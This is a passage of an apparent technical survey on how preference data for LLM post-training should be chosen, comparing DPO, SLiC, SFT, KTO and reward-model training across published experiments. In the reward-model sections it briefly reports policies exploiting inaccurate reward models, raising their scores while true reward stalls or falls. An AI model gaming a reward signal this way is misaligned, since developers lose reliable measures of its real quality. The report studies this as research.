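*CroCo* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested on-policy data in seven European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of about 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs improved EuroLLM's results on a collection of language and knowledge tests in 10 of 14 settings, which covered each of the seven languages with training on that language alone and on all seven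 together.

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott then repeated the process with responses written by a smaller model, aya-3B. The largest gain was 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. They conclude that the source of the responses matters more than the quality.

The results for training on all languages together are less clear. EuroLLM's own responses did better in five languages, by 0.6 or 0.7 points, but worse in Danish and Italian. The average gain was 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's. The largest difference came from training on Italian alone, where EuroLLM's own responses raised the score by 3.6 points and aya-3B's lowered it by 0.5.

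The experiment can't separate the effect of the responses' source from the effect of their quality, because aya-3B is the weaker model and scores lower than EuroLLM on these tests in every language. Training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses would have helped separate the two, because if aya-3B still did better with its own responses, quality couldn't be the reason.

A smaller experiment in *CroCo* compared responses written before training with responses that EuroLLM generated as it trained. On the Danish tests, the fixed responses raised the score by about 0.6 points, while the updated ones left it within 0.2 points of where it started. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott suspect that constant feedback from the same reward model amplified its biases. They treat the result as suggestive because they tested only one language and used only 16 responses per prompt for the updated version.

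## Does the training objective change which data are useful?

Someone who publishes a filtered preference dataset doesn't know how others will train on it. Some will use DPO, some another preference loss, and some will ignore the rejected responses and run SFT on the chosen ones. If the useful pairs differ between these methods, no single selection can suit everyone, even if they all start from the same model.

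The choice of data depends on the objective only if changing the objective changes the order in which datasets rank. If every dataset improves a model less under SLiC than under DPO, developers should consider that when choosing a loss, but they can still pick the same data. Pan and colleagues cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, a 2024 paper by Ivison and colleagues, among the evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO. Greater sensitivity makes good data more valuable for DPO, but the same data could still be best for both.

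### Bad examples, good comparisons

The largest differences appear between SFT and preference training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

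| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The same data harm both models under SFT and help both under DPO. This is the strongest kind of dependence, but on the training objective rather than the model.

Some of the harm could come from the learning rate, which developers usually set much higher for SFT than for DPO (40 times higher in Sun and colleagues' experiments). But Yao and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and still found a difference. SFT on 10,000 chosen UltraFeedback responses lowered Mistral's IFEval score from 52.7 to 52.3, while DPO on 10,000 pairs raised it to 54.9. Both methods lowered its MT-Bench score, SFT by 0.70 points and DPO by 0.33.

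Geng and colleagues also ran a toy experiment in which the "quality" of an answer was the number of bold section headers it contained. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headers per answer.

| Training | Headers per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headers | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headers | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headers preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
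| DPO, 2 headers preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Answers with three headers are poor examples to imitate for a model that already writes six. But when they were the preferred responses in comparisons with answers that had fewer headers, the model learned that more headers are better. Because the data included no upper limit, the model eventually made nearly every word a header.

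Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two responses. In a more realistic test, they had Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct answer the prompts from Tülu 3, an open training recipe, and always marked the larger model's response as better. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, with responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

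*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes another open model, later used this idea. It paired responses that no longer provided a training signal with even worse ones, then trained on the contrast with DPO.

### Subtracting one kind of imitation from another

The DPO gradient explains why this can work. Every pair starts with a weight of one half, so while the margins are close to zero, the average update is about

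$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[g_w]-\mathbb{E}[g_l]\Big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[g_w]$ is the direction in which SFT on the chosen responses would move the model, and $\mathbb{E}[g_l]$ is the direction in which SFT on the rejected responses would move it. Early in training, DPO therefore subtracts imitation of the rejected responses from imitation of the chosen ones. In the header experiment, SFT on three-header answers lowered the count by 1.5 and SFT on two-header answers lowered it by 3.0. Subtracting a larger fall from a smaller one gives a rise. (This predicts the direction of the change but not its size.)

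Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a simple classifier. This classifier, the student, learns to prefer one teacher's labels over those of a less accurate teacher. When the teachers agree, their effects on the student cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On those inputs exactly one teacher is right, and it is more often the better one. If the teachers are right 67% and 60% of the time and make independent errors, they disagree on 47% of inputs, and the better teacher is right on 58% of those.

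Such labels can improve even a student that is already right 80% of the time, provided that the teachers' errors don't reinforce its own. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. The student can improve if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, s,$$

where $s$ is the overlap between the student's errors and the difference between the teachers' errors. When the classifier has many parameters, errors in random directions hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. The left side shrinks as the student gets better, so a strong student needs a bigger difference between its teachers or a smaller overlap. It also has to stop in time, because long training passes on the teachers' errors as well.

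### When DPO turns into SFT

Pan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion for their version of DPO with fixed chosen responses and on-policy rejected ones. There $\mathbb{E}[g_l]$ is zero, which leaves roughly SFT. Keeping the next term of the approximation gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

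This is SFT on the chosen responses with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. The approximation replaces each pair's weight with $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{m_\theta}{4}$, which is reasonable only when the margin $m_\theta$ is small. At a margin of 4, it gives −0.5, while the true weight is 0.018.

In their experiments, the two methods performed nearly equally well. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, always with the best available responses as the chosen ones. The last column shows their ordinary DPO runs, which used the worst responses as the rejected ones. Before these runs, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

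| Prompts | SFT | DPO, rejected from the policy | DPO, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant 2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 20.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |

On the other four benchmarks, SFT and DPO with rejected responses from the policy never differed by more than 0.9 points. DPO with the worst rejected responses made a larger difference on UltraFeedback, where it beat SFT by 3.2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.1 on TruthfulQA. But switching from Open Assistant 2 to UltraFeedback raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 16 to 19 points under every method, so the objective doesn't affect which of these two datasets to choose.

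The two groups' results are compatible because their chosen responses differ in quality. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the chosen responses are much better than what the model writes, so imitating them helps and the rejected responses add little. Geng and colleagues use chosen responses that are no better than the model's own, so imitating them is useless or harmful, and the improvement has to come from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

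One of Geng and colleagues' experiments nearly reverses Pan and colleagues' setting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model from the same family. A model should learn almost nothing from imitating its own answers, so nearly all of the signal must come from moving away from the weaker ones. DPO raised the average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain from DPO is small, but the order of the results matches the theory.

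### A ranking that reverses

Geng and colleagues compared whole datasets by forming all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger model in each pair supplied the chosen responses. The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each pair's dataset with DPO, and separately ran SFT on each model's responses.

Under SFT, stronger models' responses produced steadily larger gains, with the largest coming from the 72B model. Under DPO, pairing these 72B responses with responses from the 32B or 14B model left Tülu worse than before training, while pairing 3B responses with 1.5B responses raised its score by 6.2 points. The 72B-over-32B pairs are therefore more useful than the 3B-over-1.5B pairs for SFT, but less useful for DPO.

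The reversal depends largely on the rejected responses, which SFT doesn't use. DPO improved the model whenever the 72B responses were paired with responses from a model with 7 billion parameters or fewer. With the 32B and 14B responses, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both were so much better than Tülu's own answers that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

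Across the 21 datasets, performance rose with the gap in GPT-4o's scores until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also stopped helping much once they were as good as the trained model's own. This conflicts with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters most. The objective can't explain the conflict, because both groups ran DPO on the same Tülu model. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues picked the best of five responses to each prompt, while Geng and colleagues took all the chosen responses in a dataset from one model.

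### What else separates the two responses

DPO can learn from any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* works out how much of a shortcut this creates when the same two models write every pair. Suppose that the model behind the chosen responses uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the model behind the rejected responses uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can then pick out the chosen response with accuracy

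$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's contain bullet points, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the first model's answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. This particular shortcut can't arise in SFT, which doesn't compare two answers, though the model may still copy the style.

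Some real pairs of models are even easier to tell apart. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B to 82% of prompts. For one pair of models, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold type and hash signs, separated their answers to mathematics questions almost perfectly.

The original preference data for OLMo2-1B-SFT, with responses from many models and labels from a judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models, without a judge, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. A further test trained four models on responses drawn from nine models, again without a judge, and three of the four did better than with the average single pair. Gemma2-2B gained 2.0 points over its starting score, compared with 0.8 for the average single pair.

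These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT on pairs from two Qwen models and matched the original data (55.0 against 54.8, up from 50.0 before training). In some of the failed pairings, both generators were far stronger than the 1B model, which resembles the case where Geng and colleagues also saw harm. But that doesn't explain why Qwen3-4B paired with the very weak Qwen3-0.6B also did badly. According to *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the developers of Olmo 3 found that judge-labelled pairs and pairs labelled by model size complement each other.

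### Why SLiC ignores pairs past the margin

SFT and DPO use different information, so unsurprisingly, different data can be useful for each. DPO and SLiC use the same pairs and compute the same margin $m_\theta$. They differ only in the loss they apply to it, which for SLiC is $\max(0,\,1-m_\theta)$.

While the margin is below 1, the loss is $1-m_\theta$. A small increase in the margin lowers it by the same amount, and the chain rule turns this into a parameter update of $\beta(g_w-g_l)$. Above 1, the loss is zero and stays at zero if the margin changes slightly, so its gradient is zero:

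$$-\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{SLiC}} = \begin{cases}\beta\,(g_w-g_l) & \text{if } m_\theta<1,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } m_\theta>1.\end{cases}$$

The direction is the same as in DPO, and only the weight differs.

| Margin | DPO weight | SLiC weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0 |

Since all margins start at zero, SLiC's first step is twice as long as DPO's and points the same way, so the same pairs are useful under both objectives at first. This can change only after the margins have spread out. A pair that has stopped contributing to SLiC's gradient can contribute again if training on other pairs pulls its margin back below 1.

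Wrong labels might do more damage under SLiC than under DPO. Suppose that 80 correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 1.5 and 20 mislabelled pairs have a margin of −1.5. Under DPO, the total weights are about 14.6 for the correct pairs and 16.4 for the mislabelled ones. Under SLiC, they are 0 and 20, so the model learns only from the mislabelled pairs until the margins of the correct pairs fall back below 1.

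### DPO and SLiC on the same data

Zhang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with SLiC, keeping $\beta$ at 0.1. The table shows how many points each filter added to the win rate on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with training on all the pairs with the same objective.

| Model | GPT-4 gap, DPO | GPT-4 gap, SLiC | Reward-model gap, DPO | Reward-model gap, SLiC | LossDiff-IRM, DPO | LossDiff-IRM, SLiC |
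|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.0 | +4.9 | +5.1 | +2.9 | +6.4 | +8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | +0.8 | +0.4 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +5.9 | +4.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.5 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +9.1 | +8.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +4.9 | +5.7 | +4.9 | +3.0 | +12.6 | +10.7 |
| Pythia-410M | +1.5 | −1.1 | +6.2 | +3.6 | +10.9 | +6.3 |

SLiC gave a lower win rate than DPO for every model and dataset here, including randomly chosen pairs. But LossDiff-IRM ranked first for all five models under both objectives. The GPT-4 and reward-model filters allow the cleanest comparison of DPO and SLiC because their selections don't depend on the objective, so both train on the same pairs. LossDiff-IRM scores pairs with the training loss, so its selection may change with the objective.

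The ranking of the two external filters sometimes differs between objectives. For Llama, the reward-model filter does better under DPO and the GPT-4 filter does better under SLiC. This reversal is probably noise, because on AlpacaEval the reward-model filter does better for Llama under both objectives. There is also no sign that SLiC needs cleaner labels, since filtering with the reward model helped it less than it helped DPO for four of the five models.

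The pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped are not harmful under SLiC either. Llama and Qwen models trained on only those pairs both beat their SFT versions on all three benchmarks, with win rates between 56% and 63%.

Sun and colleagues also used SLiC to repeat their comparison of on-policy and off-policy data. This table shows the length-controlled win rate after on-policy training minus the rate after off-policy training, so a positive number means the win rate was higher with on-policy data.

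| Starting point | Llama, DPO | Llama, SLiC | Zephyr, DPO | Zephyr, SLiC | Phi-2, DPO | Phi-2, SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +6.3 | +2.2 | −7.1 | −2.5 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| After an off-policy round | +12.7 | −15.5 | +9.5 | +3.7 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| After an on-policy round | +8.2 | +6.8 | −3.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The two objectives favour the same source in seven of the nine cases, usually by a smaller amount under SLiC. Of the two exceptions, Zephyr after an on-policy round is a tie under SLiC. The other is a collapse. Llama's win rate rose from 24.59% to 28.88% after an off-policy round of SLiC, and then fell to 12.66% after an on-policy round. With DPO, the same sequence took it to 40.57%. (The paper prints the fall as 11.93 points, which is the difference from the original model. The on-policy round itself cost 16.22.)

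Taken at face value, this reverses both the ranking and the sign. But on-policy data helped Llama under SLiC from both of its other starting points, so SLiC and on-policy data are unlikely to conflict in general. The hinge may not be the cause either. If the SLiC runs used the same $\beta$ of 0.01 as the DPO runs, a pair would stop contributing to the gradient only once the log-ratio difference passed 100, so most pairs would probably have kept their full weight. The second-round data also differed, because each model wrote its own responses after a different first round. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between the objectives may be responsible, but the obvious first check would be to repeat the run with other random seeds.

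### One pool of data, four objectives

Yao and colleagues tested whether data selected for one objective also work with others. They selected 1,871 responses for training Mistral with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, then reused them with DPO, ORPO and SimPO. ORPO and SimPO don't use a reference model. ORPO combines SFT on the chosen response with a term that raises the odds of that response relative to the rejected one, while SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses.

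KTO could use all 1,871 responses. The other three need a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Only 614 prompts had both, and these yielded 742 pairs. The table compares the results with those from larger, unselected datasets of 20,000 responses for KTO and 10,000 pairs for the others. Before training, Mistral scored 7.41 on MT-Bench and had a length-controlled win rate of 93.2% against an old OpenAI model.

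| Objective | MT-Bench, selected | MT-Bench, larger set | Win rate, selected | Win rate, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 7.50 | 7.25 | 95.5 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 7.35 | 7.08 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| ORPO | 7.32 | 7.42 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| SimPO | 7.38 | 7.23 | 93.8 | 91.5 |

The selected data beat the larger set under three of the four objectives, even though it gave the pairwise methods less than a tenth as many pairs. So the selection transfers fairly well across objectives. Under ORPO the ranking reversed, but the larger set led by only 0.10 points on MT-Bench and 0.7 on win rate.

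KTO had more data, in a different format, so the results don't show that it is the best of the four objectives. On MT-Bench, training on the selected data raised the model's score only under KTO. Under DPO, ORPO and SimPO, the score ended slightly below where it started, which makes the data's portability less impressive in absolute terms.

### Beta, learning rate and training length

Even with the objective fixed, its settings can in principle reverse the ranking of two datasets. Suppose that a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true quality 1, 3 and 2, and that the model starts out equally likely to give each. Two judges both favour longer answers. When an answer competes with the next shorter one, the mild judge picks the longer answer 51% of the time and the strict judge 62%. With unlimited data, Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal DPO policy gives these average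 qualities, starting from 2.00:

| Labels from | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mild judge | 2.03 | 2.10 |
| Strict judge | 2.15 | 2.01 |

At the higher $\beta$, the strict judge's labels are better because they move the model further away from short answers. At the lower $\beta$, the same labels push the model past the medium answer, and it gives the long answer nearly every time. The best dataset therefore depends on $\beta$, even though the model and the loss are the same.

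The experimental evidence on these settings is less direct. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* tried several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate and chose among them using separate benchmarks. Pairs from only two models still did worse, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. But the comparison uses only the chosen settings, and the ranking might differ at others. Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate while training Mistral on pairs sorted by difficulty, and the hard pairs lowered its performance at each rate.

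Training length can change whether a dataset looks useful, even when the model and objective stay the same. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the one-third of pairs with the highest influence scores, the loss on test pairs fell at first and rose later. Those pairs would therefore look useful after a short run and harmful after a long one.

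## Does the policy still matter when the data train a reward model?

In two-step RLHF, the policy learns from a reward model's scores rather than from the preference pairs themselves. Someone can train that reward model once and publish it for everyone to use. The value of a preference dataset would then depend only on how good a reward model it produces, not on which policy the reward model is used to train.

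This works only if a good reward model is good for every policy, and if the same preference pairs produce the best reward model regardless of which policy learns from it. Comparing finished reward models tests the first condition, but testing the second requires changing the preference data.

### How far apart are the scores?

Benchmarks usually grade a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that the speed of learning also depends on reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores of the policy's own likely responses lie:

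$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy $\pi$.

Suppose a reward model gives three responses the scores 1, 0 and 0. Policy A produces the first and second responses each half the time, so the variance of its scores is $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{2}=0.25$. Policy B produces the second and third responses each half the time. Both have the same score, so the variance is zero. The reward model is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy on any fixed set of pairs.

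Policy B can't learn anything from these scores. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is the average. Training makes a response more likely if its score is above the average and less likely if it is below. All of B's responses score exactly the average, so nothing moves.

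### Three theorems

Razin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about training time. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in vanishingly small steps. For any language model that writes one token at a time, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a given amount is then at least

$$C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

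where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the outer average runs over the training prompts. This holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's score. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. A small gradient at the start isn't enough to prove this, because the gradient could grow quickly, so the proof also shows that low variance keeps it from doing so.

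The bound guarantees slow learning when variance is low, but a policy with high variance can still learn slowly or learn the wrong thing. The factor $C$ depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the maximum response length and how strongly the parameters affect the model's outputs. It shrinks with the square of the maximum length, so for long responses the theorem describes a trend but can't predict how many training steps are needed.

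The second theorem shows that a policy can learn more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model than from a very inaccurate one. The theorem holds when the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every response and the penalty is small enough. Suppose four responses are listed from best to worst. The scores 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 rank every pair correctly but differ very little. The scores 1, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 rank only three of the six pairs correctly, but they put the best response far above the others, so the policy learns to write it sooner. With 1,000 responses, a reward model that ranked correctly only the pairs containing the best response would have an accuracy of 0.2%.

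In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying the flat scores by a large number made no difference to the trends. They argue that real training estimates the gradient from samples, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise. It also doesn't help a policy like B, whose likely responses all have the same score.

Under the same assumptions about the policy and penalty, the third theorem states that there are two reward models and two groups of policies such that each reward model trains a different group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, although all the policies start with the same average true reward. In the three-response example, suppose that the first and third responses are equally good and the second is bad. Policy A learns from the scores 1, 0 and 0 but not from 0, 0 and 1, and the reverse is true for policy B.

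However, the scores 1, 0 and 1, which are also the most accurate, would teach both policies. The theorem therefore proves that the better of two flawed reward models can depend on the policy. It does not show whether a reward model without such flaws would work for every policy.

The result also depends on how developers use the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes several responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N sampling, whatever the policy.

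### Four reward models and six policies

Razin and colleagues also trained each of six starting policies with each of four public reward models. They used UltraFeedback prompts and RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares sampled responses with each other. Because human judgements are expensive, they used another reward model, ArmoRM, to stand in for the true reward. The table shows how much the true reward rose, in standard deviations of the starting policy's rewards. The first row gives each reward model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench.

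| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench score* | *90.9* | *88.4* | *74.5* | *65.4* |
| Pythia-1B, SFT | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, SFT | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
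| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smallest policies did best with a different reward model, although Pythia-1B's top two are practically tied. This is the result that Razin and colleagues emphasise. But all three larger policies did best with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which also has the highest benchmark score. (For the 3B Instruct model, its lead is within the noise.)

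The largest lead in the table also disappeared under a different training method. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best reward model for the Llama-3.2-1B SFT model with RLOO, but with GRPO, a similar method, it had the lowest average of the four. A smaller reversal appeared under both methods, with GRM-Gemma-2-2B beating GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Pythia-1B but losing to it for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

So the ranking of reward models probably varies somewhat between policies, which is the middle version of the dependence view. Every reward model improved every policy, so I see no sign of the strongest version.

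Reward variance alone would have been a poor basis for choosing among the four reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies but produced the smallest true gain for four of the six. Training Pythia-1B with it raised the reward model's score by 0.474 but the true reward by only 0.108. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on the policies' own responses, so the policies quickly learned to raise its scores without improving much on the true reward.

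These results are about finished reward models, which differ in size, base model and training method as well as in preference data, so they don't show which preference pairs would suit which policy.

### Does the reward model have to match the policy?

A reward model is usually a language model further trained to output scores. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of this base model matters a great deal. They used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. The reward models were trained on the Tulu preference mix (270,000 pairs), the Skywork mix (80,000 pairs), or both.

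The table leaves out three controls trained on reversed labels. Its last two columns are averages over sets of downstream tests. In best-of-16, the reward model picked from 16 responses by the untrained policy.

| Base of reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Both | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
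| Tulu | Skywork | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama Instruct | Both | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the highest benchmark scores, yet they raised the policy's score by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The Tulu-based reward models trained on the same preference data raised it by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Lowering the penalty for diverging from the reference model did not eliminate the difference.

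The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking from the 16 candidates, which Tulu had written, so the poor PPO results don't come from misjudging Tulu's responses. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour responses from their own base model, but they don't show that this explains the PPO results.

The experiment used a single policy, so it can't show whether Llama-based reward models would do better with a Llama policy or are just bad for PPO. The "same lineage" condition that Malik and colleagues recommend is also narrow here, because Tulu and Llama Instruct were both built from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Razin and colleagues' results don't fit a general same-lineage rule, since a reward model built on Gemma was among the best for Pythia-1B.

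Only the Skywork row concerns the preference data. With the same base model, training on Skywork pairs alone gave a worse result than training on Tulu pairs. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because PPO used prompts from the Tulu mix. But the result could also be due to the Skywork mix being less than a third of the size, or to the Tulu mix including responses written by the policy itself.

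They advise developers to take the preference data and training procedure behind a successful reward model and apply them to a model related to the policy, instead of reusing the finished reward model. This is fairly good news for people who publish preference datasets, since under this advice the data can be reused even when the reward model can't.

### Whose responses should train the reward model?

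In another experiment, Razin and colleagues varied the preference data directly. They trained five reward models on the same 33,135 UltraFeedback prompts, but changed how many of the prompts were paired with two responses from the policy, a Pythia-2.8B model after SFT. The other prompts kept their original UltraFeedback pairs. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs, so differences between the reward models can't be due to the labeller.

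| Prompts with the policy's own responses | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.640 | 0.616 | 0.587 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 0.630 | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.754 | 0.762 |

Training the reward model on more of the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance and made the model better at judging that policy's responses. It also made the model worse at judging UltraFeedback's responses, so a benchmark built from public responses would rank these five reward models in nearly the reverse order. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses worked poorly for training the policy.

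The experiments also included an artificial reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.111, made by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This gave the policy almost no signal on those prompts. As the second theorem predicts, the model raised the true reward more slowly than the less accurate ones did, though a real reward model is unlikely to fail in this way.

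More surprisingly, training on an imperfect reward model beat training on ArmoRM for the first couple of epochs, although ArmoRM defined the true reward but had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped helping sooner than ArmoRM did, and the true reward could even fall as the policy exploited their mistakes.

Across the reward models in this experiment, variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward after one epoch. In three repetitions with a 1B policy, the correlations were only 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in all four cases (0.94, 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73).

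In the repetition with the weakest correlation, the policy had gone through SFT on UltraFeedback responses, so its own answers resembled the dataset's. The source of the pairs hardly affected the reward variance here, which stayed between 0.69 and 0.76, although training on the policy's own responses still raised accuracy on those responses from 0.57 to 0.70. Public preference data may therefore work better for a policy whose responses already resemble those in the data.

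This is good evidence that a reward model's training data should resemble the policy's responses. A stronger test would swap the reward models, using one trained on Pythia's responses to train a Llama policy and one trained on Llama's responses to train a Pythia policy.

### Collecting new preferences as the policy changes

The policy's responses change during training, so even pairs from the starting policy become less representative of what it produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why collecting more of these pairs may not fix this. With unlimited pairs, the reward model would approximate the true reward as closely as it can on the starting policy's responses. But if it can't represent the true reward exactly, a different approximation is best for later responses.

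Suppose that answers are best at 300 words and get worse equally on both sides, and that the reward model's score can only be a linear function of length. The starting policy writes answers of 100 or 200 words. Longer answers are better in this range, so the reward model learns an upward slope. After some training, the policy writes answers of 400 or 500 words, where shorter is better, but the reward model still favors longer ones. A million more comparisons between 100-word and 200-word answers would not correct the slope, but a few comparisons between 400-word and 500-word answers would reverse it.

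In this example, the comparisons of short answers are useful at first and harmful later in the same training run, although their labels are correct throughout.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error of the whole RLHF procedure and reaches a compatible conclusion. More preference data can improve the reward model's fit to the responses it trains on, while data closer to the policy's responses can reduce the mismatch between those training responses and the ones the model later scores. The analysis doesn't determine how many labels to allocate to each.

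Developers were already collecting fresh preferences before most of this theory existed. An early example is *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which, according to *D2PO* (2024), collected preferences on the model's outputs as they changed during training, instead of labelling one fixed set at the start. *D2PO* does something similar with a limited number of labels, updating the reward model on new preferences while the policy trains. It notes that neither theory nor experiment had settled which approach makes the best use of those labels.

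The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise recommends preference data from the policy or a closely related model, but says the need for this is "not well documented". It cites the several rounds of training behind Llama 2 and early versions of Claude as indirect support, but those rounds could have helped just by adding more data.

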